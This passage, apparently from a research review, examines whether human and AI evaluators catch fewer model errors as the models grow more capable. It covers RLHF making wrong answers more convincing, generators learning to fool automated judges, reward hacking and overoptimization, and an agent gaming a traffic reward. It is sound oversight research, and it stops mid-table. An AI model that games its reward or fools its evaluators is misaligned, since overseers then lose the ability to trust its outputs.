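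The human evidence on the sneaky prover is weaker because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people had a minute per solution. They saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue could have influenced the results. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice cannot, because it should have made people better at finding errors.

*Prover-Verifier Games* does not establish that training for checkability is the only way to keep human evaluators accurate. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that stopping the correctness-only training early would also give a weaker but more legible model. A fair test would have people judge two models with the same success rate, one from each kind of training. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a method that could allow a closer comparison. One model learns to solve problems, and a separate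 "translator" rewrites its solutions in a form that is easier to check. If people judged each solution before and after translation, the problem and the solver's capability would stay the same.

### Capability and human accuracy can move separately

| Reward in training | Change in capability | Change in human judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect stand-in for human approval (Wen and colleagues) | Hardly any | Many more errors accepted |
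| True correctness (Wen and colleagues) | Rose | Much smaller rise in errors accepted |
| Correct answers only (Kirchner and colleagues) | Rose strongly | Less accurate |
| Correct answers that a small verifier accepts (Kirchner and colleagues) | Rose, but less | By the end, about as accurate as before training |

Human accuracy fell in one case where the model's capability hardly changed, and did not fall in another where capability rose. Capability alone therefore does not determine how well people can judge a model; what the training rewards also matters. Two models with the same success rate could differ greatly in how many of their errors people miss. This makes studies that compare models from different developers harder to interpret, because those models differ in both training and capability.

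Kirchner and colleagues' correctness-only experiment measures human accuracy at three points, one more than Wen and colleagues' comparisons. Three points are still too few to identify a threshold, and the horizontal axis is training steps, not capability. The measurements during prover-verifier training add more points, but human accuracy rises over those rounds, so they can't show the shape of a decline.

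The results hint that training outcomes may change abruptly with verifier size. Training followed much the same course with verifiers between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a verifier at one ten-thousandth of that budget, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were again hard to read, though the prover performed well. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused both failures.

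## Models trained against an automated judge

Wen and colleagues had human judgments from only two stages of training, but an automated judge can score every output a generator produces during training. If the tasks have answer keys that the judge never sees, researchers can calculate the judge's detection rate every few steps and plot it. The tasks come from the same pool throughout training, so they do not get harder.

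Wang's experiments on school mathematics show how much data this can yield. Each training step produced 64 solutions, and he measured detection over windows of five steps, so a run of 150 steps had 30 windows. His smaller generator initially got about 78% of its solutions wrong, so each early window contained about 250 errors.

### The judge or the gap

Wang asked what determines how fast and how far a generator learns to fool its judge. Under the "gap account", it depends on the judge's lead in capability over the generator, and under the "judge account", it depends on the judge's quality, whichever generator it faces. Giving the same generator a better judge cannot separate the two accounts, because it also widens the lead. A fair test needs pairings in which the better judge has the smaller lead because it faces a stronger generator.

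He trained two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, in 12 combinations with eight judges. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the answer key. As a measure of a judge's quality he used the AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead is then

logit(AUC) − logit(generator's accuracy), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)).

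Before training, Wang set each judge's cutoff so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions, and he left the cutoff there. If D₀ is the detection rate at the start and D the rate later on, the share of detection that the judge has lost is

h = 1 − D/D₀.

A fall in detection from 0.84 to 0.53, for example, gives h = 0.37. The onset is the first step at which h reaches a chosen level (0.3 or 0.5) in two consecutive windows. The plateau is the value of h over steps 101 to 150.

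Setting the acceptance rate to 80% also makes it possible to compare the two generators before any training. All four judges caught a smaller share of the larger generator's errors than of the smaller one's, by 6 to 11 percentage points. Difficulty may explain some of this gap, even though both generators attempted the same problems.

Wang chose two pairs of combinations in advance. In each pair, the first combination has the larger lead but the worse judge.

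| Pair | Generator | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until h = 0.3 | Steps until h = 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 2.40 | 17.4 | 25.8 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 1.49 | 44.8 | 89.9 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 14.0 | 19.4 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.99 | 22.5 | 37.0 | 0.65 |

If the lead set the pace, the judge with the larger lead should have held out at least as long as the other. In both pairs it failed sooner and lost more of its detection. (Wang had planned the comparison at h = 0.5 and added the other two later.)

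The results for all 12 combinations are less decisive. The plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with its lead (−0.80 to 0.34). The interval for the difference between these correlations reaches zero, and the true intervals are wider because the combinations share models. Neither the judge's AUC nor its lead was clearly correlated with the onset.

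A judge's size is a poor predictor of how well it withstands having a model trained against it. Larger judges lost less detection than smaller ones from the same family, but at 7 to 8 billion parameters the plateau with the smaller generator was 0.37 for a Qwen judge, 0.67 for a Llama judge and 0.85 for an OLMo judge. Accuracy on a fixed set of outputs doesn't fully predict it either. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models on creative writing with two kinds of judge. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on fixed examples, but in seven of eight settings a third, larger model rated the writer trained with the non-reasoning judge as better.

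Every judge in Wang's main design was at least as large as the generator, so the experiments provide little evidence about what happens once a generator becomes more capable than its judge. He added one combination with a smaller judge, pairing a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the 1.5-billion-parameter generator. The two solved similar shares of the problems (58.5% and 61%), so even here the judge was hardly less capable than the generator. It lost 30% of its error detection after 18 steps, compared with 17 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with a similar AUC. Both judges ended up missing almost every error, so their plateaus could not differ much.

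The study is a single-author preprint with two to four runs per combination. Wang discloses that an AI agent did the computations and wrote the manuscript, and he says he checked all the numbers. He fixed the plan for each stage before running it and lists his deviations. I would still want a replication before relying on the comparison of the two accounts.

### The curves and the cutoff

Detection fell early in training and then levelled off. This could partly have come from a change in which problems the generator got wrong, so Wang also followed 324 problems that both generators had failed in every attempt before training. The table shows h on these problems for the smaller generator.

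| Judge | Steps 1–50 | Steps 51–100 | Steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

The values are close to those for all problems, so a shift towards harder problems does not explain the decline. This is some of the best evidence that outputs can become harder to judge while the tasks stay the same.

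The measured onset depends partly on the chosen cutoff. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the smaller generator took an estimated 49 steps to reach h = 0.3 and the larger one 45, but at h = 0.5 the estimates were 192 and 90. The gap at 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that the larger model learned to fool the judge twice as fast. Both generators plateaued slightly below 0.5, so small fluctuations determined whether a run reached it, and only one of the smaller generator's four runs did.

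### A judge that the generator overtakes

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the case that Wang's design leaves out. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting flaws in how it is given, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning with an AI judge in place of people. The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training and could solve 67% of the validation problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that, soon overtook the judge and peaked at 73%.

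Kenton and colleagues measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect judgments and 0 for judgments unrelated to the truth. In terms of the acceptance rate A, the detection rate D, the share p of outputs that are correct and the share q that the judge accepts,

MCC = (A + D − 1) √(p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))).

The MCC therefore depends on p, but not much in this range. With A = 0.95 and D = 0.50, it is 0.53 whether the generator gets 65% or 75% of the problems right. A clear fall in the MCC means the judge has become worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

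The MCC fell steadily during training, while the reward kept rising and the generator's accuracy eventually declined. Kenton and colleagues describe no abrupt change when the generator overtook the judge. This is only mild evidence against a threshold at equal capability, because the generator was never more than about six points ahead.

Removing the judge's hidden reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words let the generator learn to exploit the judge faster. This result fits both of Wang's accounts, since the changes make the judge worse and also reduce its lead over the generator.

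They also tested a form of debate, in which the model learned to write critiques of its own solutions and the judge read both. The judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without critiques and 77.3% with the answer key as the reward. Part of the stability may come from slower training, since the learning rate was a quarter of the usual one and only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems. Slower training alone would not explain the higher peak. The critiques needed a word limit because, in early trials without one, the critic won on almost every problem, which means the judge was rejecting correct solutions too.

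### More convincing at constant accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without an answer key, and was then trained to prefer the ones it had accepted. (This is not the Zhou of *Variation in Verification*.) Zhou told the model to answer without extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low.

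During training, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. The increase came from wrong answers. In the run that Zhou reports in detail, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers both before and after training, but the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 35% to 9%. Other judges also rejected fewer wrong answers, although the model had not trained against them. The share fell from 43% to 23% for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge and from 52% to 43% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the judge did not become more lenient.

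In longer runs, acceptance rose to around 90% and stayed there. Each round of training had up to 96 updates, and most of the decline came between the first two measurements, so it is impossible to tell from these data whether the decline was gradual.

Zhou's main measure is the share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct. It can never exceed 1 − accuracy, so it is risky for comparing generators of different capability. When the model was allowed to reason at length, it got 84% right and the difference was only 0.09, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. A plot of this measure against capability would suggest that the problem disappears as models improve, even if the judge accepts more than half of their errors.

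The judge accepted 72% of the trained model's wrong answers when it was told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. The generator, the judge and the problems were the same in both cases, so the capability gap cannot explain the difference. Answering first requires a judge that can solve the problems, as this one could 93% of the time. In a programming experiment, it made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse.

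### Smooth curves and abrupt drops in earlier work

The dispute over shape is older than these experiments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then optimised a generator against the imitations and tracked the "true" reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the generator's outputs have moved from where they started. The true reward followed one of two formulas:

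- Best-of-n sampling, where the generator writes n answers and the reward model picks one: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both curves rise and then fall. The first reaches its peak of α²/(4β) at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the value of d where it occurs. Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. They fitted the best-of-n formula to values of n up to 1,000, and it also held in a later test with n up to 60,000.

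Reward models of every size performed barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved only with more. Gao and colleagues left out two very small reward models that performed near chance and did not fit the trend.

In the same year as Gao and colleagues' study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on rewards that differed slightly from what the designers wanted. They varied the size of the network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned more of the specified reward and less of the true one, and in some cases the true reward fell sharply at a certain level of capability. In a traffic simulation, for example, the reward was the average speed of all cars, and the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. Small networks merged, while larger ones stopped on the slip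 road. This kept the other cars moving quickly but increased the average journey time.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers varied different things. Gao and colleagues got their smooth curves by varying the reward model and the amount of optimisation. They tried only two sizes of generator, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. They also warned that the trends might break down, perhaps through phase changes, once models could actively manipulate the reward model. Both groups measured the quality of what the model did, not how often an evaluator caught its errors, so neither result directly shows how evaluator accuracy changes.

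Later work has extended the smooth formula but has not settled what happens as generators improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, and treats that amount and the distance d as separate limits.

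Studies disagree about how the generator's size affects reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak judge at a similar rate, much as Gao and colleagues would have expected. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold-like pattern in one coding environment, where the rate of reward hacking was already 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found a smaller gap for stronger models.

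Some of these comparisons use models that differ in much more than size. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not infer a general effect of scale from such rates, because they do not separate the effect of scale from the effects of training, prompting or task choice. A sudden change may also come from the reward rather than the generator. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that changing the reward can make a model jump from one strategy to another.

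### From an onset in training to a threshold in capability

A generator's capability may hardly change during training, so a sudden loss of detection does not show that judges fail at a particular level of capability. In Wang's experiments, no combination raised the generator's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points at any stage. With the weakest judges, the generator's accuracy fell, in one case from 33% to 2%. A plot of detection against capability would then show the judge doing worst when the generator was least capable.

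A generator can seem to start exploiting a judge suddenly even if every training step has the same effect. Suppose that 0.1% of its solutions exploit a weakness in the judge, and that each step multiplies the odds of such a solution by 1.2. The share is 4% after 20 steps, 50% after 38 and 98% after 60. If such solutions are rarer at first, the timing of the increase depends more on chance. At 64 solutions per step, an exploit found in 0.01% of solutions appears about once in 156 steps, and training cannot reward it until it appears.

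Zhou's runs with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, look like this kind of accident. He repeated the same training with five different random seeds. In three runs, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted rose from 54% to between 75% and 82%, while accuracy barely changed. In the other two, that share did not rise. As with Zhao and colleagues' small models, a single run per model could have been misleading.

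The onset also depends on the training method. *SimHack* (2026) defines it as the first step at which at least half of the outputs exploit the reward. A model that exploited the reward more often at the start did not necessarily reach that point sooner, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training settings. In the example above, a weakness in 1% of solutions takes 48 steps to reach half of them if its odds grow by a factor of 1.1 per step, ten more than the rarer weakness with a factor of 1.2.

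Capability could still matter, for instance by making a model more likely to discover a weakness by chance. Whether its effect appears as a threshold would then depend on when training stops. The table continues the example for three invented generators, with odds growing by a factor of 1.2 per step.

| Initial share of solutions that exploit the weakness | After 20 steps | After 40 steps | After 80 steps |
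|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (least capable) | 0.4% | 13% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 60% | over 99% |
| 1% (most capable) | 28% | 94% | over 99% |

After 40 training steps, the judge seems to begin failing somewhere between the first and third generators, and after 80 steps it has failed with all of them. Pan and colleagues counted training length as one form of capability, so any sharp drop they found as training length increased would mark the point in training when the judge began to fail. It would not show that more capable models are harder to judge.

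Plateaus depend less on the stopping point, so they are a better basis for comparing generators. Wang trained both of his generators against four of his judges. Against three of them, the larger generator had a lower plateau (0.97 compared with 0.98, 0.65 with 0.82, and 0.80 with 0.83). Against the fourth, its plateau was higher (0.41 compared with 0.37), but the difference vanished after he corrected for misread answers. None of this suggests that the larger generator was better at learning to fool a judge, but two generators of at most 1.5 billion parameters could not reveal a threshold at larger sizes.

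## Human checking at different levels of difficulty and error frequency

Before-and-after training studies keep the questions the same, so they reveal little about how difficulty affects human checkers. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) covers a much wider range of difficulty, from three-letter anagrams to graduate-level chemistry. *Variation in Verification* is by a different Zhou. The 2024 study, published in *Nature*, used models from 2020 to 2023, so its figures describe an earlier generation of AI.

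### Thirty-two models and two surveys

The study tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the BigScience project. They attempted thousands of tasks of five kinds, each worded in 15 ways, and produced about 4.2 million answers.

In a first survey (S1), people estimated how likely others were to fail at a task. The researchers used these estimates to turn simple features, such as the number of letters in an anagram, into a difficulty score from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means people expect the average person to fail half the time. The last column of the table describes what a careful check would involve.

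| Task | Example and its difficulty score | Feature behind the score | What a check involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 24427 + 7120 (35) | Number of carries | Repeating the sum |
| Anagrams | "ngiotuq" (50) | Number of letters | Comparing letters with those of a real word |
| Geography | Largest city within 98 km of Altea (93) | How little known the city is | Ruling out every larger city in range |
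| Science | Choosing the reagents missing from a reaction (nearly 100) | Human ratings | Knowing the subject or working out the answer |
| Transforming text | Shortening two talks in an agenda (55) | Amount of text and editing | Comparing input and output line by line |

In a second survey (S2), people classified each model output as correct, incorrect or avoidant (not answering the question), or said they were unsure. The only tasks on which people rarely mistook a wrong answer for a right one were easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. People could tell which tasks were hard, but they did not reject more outputs on those tasks.

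Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don’t have all the answers* reports that the volunteers typically mistook between 10% and 40% of wrong answers for right ones. If all their other responses to wrong answers count as rejections, they detected between 60% and 90% of the errors. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, concluded that "Humans are not able to supervise these models". That is a strong conclusion to draw from these rates, but it makes more sense given that the team was looking for a range of difficulty where people can rely on a model because they catch almost every error.

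The researchers plot these mistakes against difficulty for each kind of task, but do not separate them by generator. The article itself does not state how many people took part in the second survey or which models' outputs they saw. The study therefore shows how human checking varies with difficulty, but not whether a stronger model's errors are harder to see on the same task.

If the outputs came from several models, pooling them could have distorted the difficulty curve, as it could in *Variation in Verification*. The distortion may have been smaller here, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard tasks and had no clear advantage on easy ones.

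The "avoidant" category is important for comparing generations of models because early models often gave no answer, while later ones gave plausible wrong answers instead. Suppose people recognise every non-answer and catch 60% of wrong answers from any model. If an early model produces 50 non-answers and 30 wrong answers, people catch 68 of its 80 failures, or 85%. If a later model produces 60 wrong answers and no non-answers, they catch 36, or 60%. A study that counted non-answers as errors would report a 25-point fall in the share of errors caught, even though people were equally good at spotting wrong answers from both models.

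### Hard to solve, easy to check

The hardest anagram among the article's examples is "elmtweoascnednkg", with a difficulty score of 97. Few people would find the solution, but anyone who sees "acknowledgements" can check it by matching the 16 letters. The geography questions are harder to check. Someone who sees a proposed answer to the Altea question still has to think of every other city in range, which is most of the work of answering it. Both tasks count as very hard by the share of people expected to fail, but people can check the anagram in seconds.

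Adjusting for how hard tasks are to *solve* can therefore leave part of the confound in place. Suppose a study includes anagrams and geography questions with the same pass rate, and people catch 90% of errors on anagrams and 40% on geography, whichever model made them. A weak model's errors are split evenly between the two, so people catch 65% of them. A newer model handles letters well, and 90% of its errors are in geography, so people catch only 45% of them. Detection falls by 20 percentage points even though the tasks are equally hard to solve and neither model hides its errors better. Comparing both models on the same individual tasks would avoid this problem.

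The difference in difficulty between checking and solving also varies between ordinary exam subjects. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 32 graduates answer exam questions, either alone or after reading two other people's solutions. (The RLHF study is by a different Wen.) The results below are for 64 questions per subject.

| Subject | Correct when solving alone | Correct after reading two solutions | Average minutes, alone and after reading |
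|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 58% | 18.4, 17.0 |
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 14.6, 14.6 |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 17.8, 13.9 |
| Visual puzzles | 65% | 75% | 16.7, 16.0 |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 16.3, 15.5 |

The gain was 16 points in mathematics and seven in Chinese reading. Two solutions also give the reader two extra opinions, so the gain does not measure only how easy checking is. A majority vote among five people who each solved the question alone did about as well as one person who had read two solutions (82% in mathematics and 80% in Chinese reading).

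### The same people judging a small and a large model

Wen, Lou and colleagues then replaced the human solutions with those of two AI models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. They chose harder questions, on which both models did better than the participants. They mainly wanted to know whether people can oversee a model more easily by reading its critique of its own work, then its critique of that critique, and so on. In the first condition, participants saw two of the model's solutions and gave their own answer to the question. In the second, they also saw two critiques by the model, and in the third, they also saw two critiques of those critiques.

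| Exam and model | Model's solutions correct | People alone | People with solutions | People with critiques | People with critiques of critiques | Average lead over the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B | 46.1% | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% | 6.5 points |
| Mathematics, 72B | 63.3% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% | 5.2 points |
| English, 7B | 52.3% | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 3.9 points |
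| English, 72B | 65.6% | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 1.3 points |

The last column compares people's accuracy with that of the latest AI output they could see, averaged over the three conditions. The researchers write that people were consistently more accurate than that output, but they were more accurate in only ten of the twelve comparisons.

People mostly gave more right answers when they judged the larger model, but this does not show that its errors were easier to catch. In mathematics, copying one of the model's solutions would have scored 46% with the small model and 63% with the large one. The difference between people's accuracy and the model's is a better measure of how well they caught errors. People's lead was smaller with the larger model on both exams, as one would expect if its errors were harder to see.

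The samples are far too small to support a trend. The percentages are consistent with 64 judgments per condition, which gives each percentage a standard error of about six points, while the differences in average lead are only 1.3 and 2.6 points. Even with larger samples, two model sizes would not be enough to reveal a threshold.

It would have been more informative to break down the human participants' results by how many of the two solutions were right, as the researchers did for AI critics. On questions that were hard for it, Qwen2.5-14B gave the right answer 98.4% of the time when both solutions were right, 55.5% when one was, and 1.1% when neither was. Its overall accuracy therefore depended heavily on the mix of right and wrong solutions it judged. The same breakdown for humans would have approximated a detection rate for each model size.

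### Questions that models and people both get wrong

The confound depends on the tasks models fail on also being hard for people. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected answers from 416 people to 3,957 questions about AI safety, such as whether a model is lying or an agent's plan is dangerous, and compared them with those of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people.

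People working without AI help were right on 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Their accuracy on the questions it got right works out at about 76%, so many of the same questions were hard for both. Labeling errors may explain some of this overlap, because the researchers accepted datasets with up to 10% wrong labels.

When people chose among three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 37% without help to 21%. Their accuracy on the questions it had got right rose by seven points. A different kind of help from Gemini had similar results. The questions were the same with and without help, so their difficulty cannot explain the fall, although Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

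The wrong suggestions appear to have been actively convincing. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another candidate on the list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test about lying models, and 16% on a test about values. The candidates appeared in random order, without the model's ranking, so a random pick would have been right at least a third of the time. Either the rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people already shared the model's mistake.

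The study cannot show which model's errors are harder to catch, because each model came with its own form of help. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes closer to varying difficulty on purpose. It changes how many errors an AI tool makes and whether they fall on easy or hard tasks, but it measures how much people then use the tool, not whether they notice the errors. No human study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied both task difficulty and the generator while recording whether people caught the errors. Wen, Lou and colleagues' comparison of two model sizes perhaps comes closest.

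### People miss more when there is less to find

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner described this effect in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and Wolfe and others later found it in newly trained airport screeners. Someone checking AI outputs is searching for errors, and better models make fewer of them.

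The effect also occurs among people who label data for AI systems. In the experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer targets and raised more false alarms as targets became more common. In one experiment, individuals missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of items were targets.

Taking a majority vote among several people does not fix an individual miss rate above 50%. If nine people each independently miss a target 30% of the time, the majority misses it only 10% of the time, but if each misses it 55% of the time, the majority misses it 62% of the time. The researchers saw this reversal in their data. More judgments per item reduced almost every kind of error, but not misses in the condition where individuals already missed more than half of the targets.

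No experiment seems to have tested the rarity effect on people who check AI outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) argues that reviewers of AI outputs check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, but it relies on earlier research rather than its own test.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which on its own answered 75% of them correctly. Showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. All the participants heard that the model was usually right, so the results do not show the effect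 of a different error rate.

### How rarity can look like sophistication

A simple model from the psychology of perception shows the problem. Suppose an evaluator forms an impression of how suspicious each output looks. For correct outputs these impressions follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and for wrong outputs the mean is d = 1.5. The evaluator rejects everything above a cutoff. If p is the share of outputs that are correct, the cutoff that gives the most right verdicts is

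d/2 + ln(p / (1 − p)) / d.

The cutoff rises as errors become rarer, because a suspicious-looking output is then more likely to be correct.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Detection rate | Acceptance rate | Balanced accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 2% | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Detection falls sharply even though wrong outputs look equally suspicious in every row. Balanced accuracy also drops almost to chance, because here the evaluator's behaviour changes with p. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one could easily conclude, wrongly, that the strong model's errors are better hidden.

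The decline can also imitate the logistic curve that one might expect from a growing capability gap. If all tasks have difficulty β and the generator's success follows the Rasch model, then ln(p / (1 − p)) is simply θ − β, where θ is the generator's ability. The detection rate is

D = Φ(d/2 − (θ − β)/d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 1.5, it is 77% when ability equals difficulty, 53% when ability is one unit higher, 28% at two units and 11% at three. This is a smooth S-shaped decline in which the generator's only contribution is to make fewer errors.

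People may adjust much less than this ideal evaluator. An evaluator who set the cutoff separately for each task would reject more outputs on hard tasks, where errors are common, but the people in the *Nature* study did not. They might still adjust to the overall frequency of errors they had seen so far, as the labellers seem to have done.

The AUC, which Wang used for his judges, can distinguish the effect of rarer errors from the effect of a more sophisticated model. It measures how well people rank wrong outputs as more suspicious than correct ones. If rarer errors only make people raise their cutoff for flagging an output, they miss more errors and accept more correct outputs, but the AUC stays the same (0.86 in every row of the table). If a more sophisticated model makes errors harder to see, the AUC falls. This test works less well if rarity also makes people read less carefully, as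 Naito suggests, because the AUC would then fall too.

This objection does not apply to some of the earlier human results. In the RLHF study, correctness hardly changed during training, so people saw errors about equally often before and after. Kirchner and colleagues showed people equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The effect also cannot explain the results for AI evaluators in *Variation in Verification* if they made each judgment without access to earlier ones, because they could not have learned how common errors were.

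In "consultancy" experiments, a model argues for one answer to a question and a judge decides whether to believe it. The experimenters assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so errors never become rare. According to Recchia and colleagues, Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Because right and wrong answers were equally common, an equal rise in agreement for both would have left accuracy unchanged, so agreement must have risen more when the consultant was wrong. The stronger model itself seems to make judging harder in these experiments, although it argues for wrong answers on instruction rather than by honest mistake.

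### Volume can produce a kink

Better models may also lower the share of errors that reviewers catch, because people use the models more and reviewers run out of time. Naito describes this as a capacity limit. If V outputs arrive in a period and each takes L hours to check properly, reviewers need V × L hours but have only C hours. He cites evidence from patent offices, where promotions that reduced examiners' time per application led to less searching, more approvals and weaker patents.

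Suppose that reviewers can properly check 100 outputs a week, that they catch 80% of the errors in those, and that they approve the rest unread. The detection rate is then

D = 0.8 × min(1, C / (V × L)).

The detection rate stays at 80% up to 100 outputs a week, then falls to 40% at 200 and 20% at 400. If each new generation of models produces more outputs to review, a plot of detection against capability would show a flat line followed by a sudden decline. The decline would start where the reviewers ran out of time, and hiring more reviewers would move that point even if the models did not change.

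## Planted errors and expert review of real AI work

Most of the studies so far used tasks with answer keys, but much of the work people now give AI, such as writing a research report, has none. Researchers can still measure evaluators on such work by planting an error in an output and checking whether the evaluator notices it. They know that the error exists and where it is, so they don't have to worry about faulty answer keys. They can also show every evaluator the same error, so differences in detection can't be due to differences in the errors.

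Planted errors reveal less about the model that generated the output. Detection depends on how subtle the error is, and whoever plants it controls that, regardless of which model wrote the rest.

### Experts checking an AI judge's scores

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge that rates teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each aspect, rated their agreement on a five-point scale, and could change their own rating. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points higher or lower. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

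The analysis compares 26 planted errors with 80 correct scores. If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a rejection, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly rejected 10% of the correct scores. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 0.67.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both depend on where the researchers set the cutoff for a rejection. The AUC, which Wang used for his judges, covers every cutoff. It is the area under the curve that plots the first rate against the second as the cutoff moves, and it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

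The experts' AUC was 0.77, so they could tell the two apart better than a reader might infer from the 44%. In the normal-distribution model from the previous section, an evaluator with an AUC of 0.77 catches about 41% of errors at a 10% false-alarm rate and about 70% at a 30% rate. The experts therefore missed some errors because they were reluctant to reject a score.

Larger errors were easier to catch. The experts caught 29% of the scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. Planting errors lets researchers vary their size, which is a strength of the method, but 26 errors at three sizes are too few to show a threshold. All the scores came from one AI system, so the study cannot show the effect of generator capability either.

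Dong and colleagues discarded planted errors that experts could not have verified from the video alone. The remaining ones are more certain to be real errors, but probably also easier to catch. This screening might remove mistakes like one in a video whose narrator placed DNA replication in the first stage of meiosis instead of before it. The AI judge flagged that mistake, but all 12 experts initially accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

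### AI judges checking research agents

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, planted faults in the work of AI research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report with citations. A language model altered only one step or passage. Two people then checked that the altered version contained the intended fault, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. This produced 472 pairs. Fourteen AI judges scored the two versions separately, and a judge succeeded if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

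| Location | Fault | Pairs | Best judge for this fault | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
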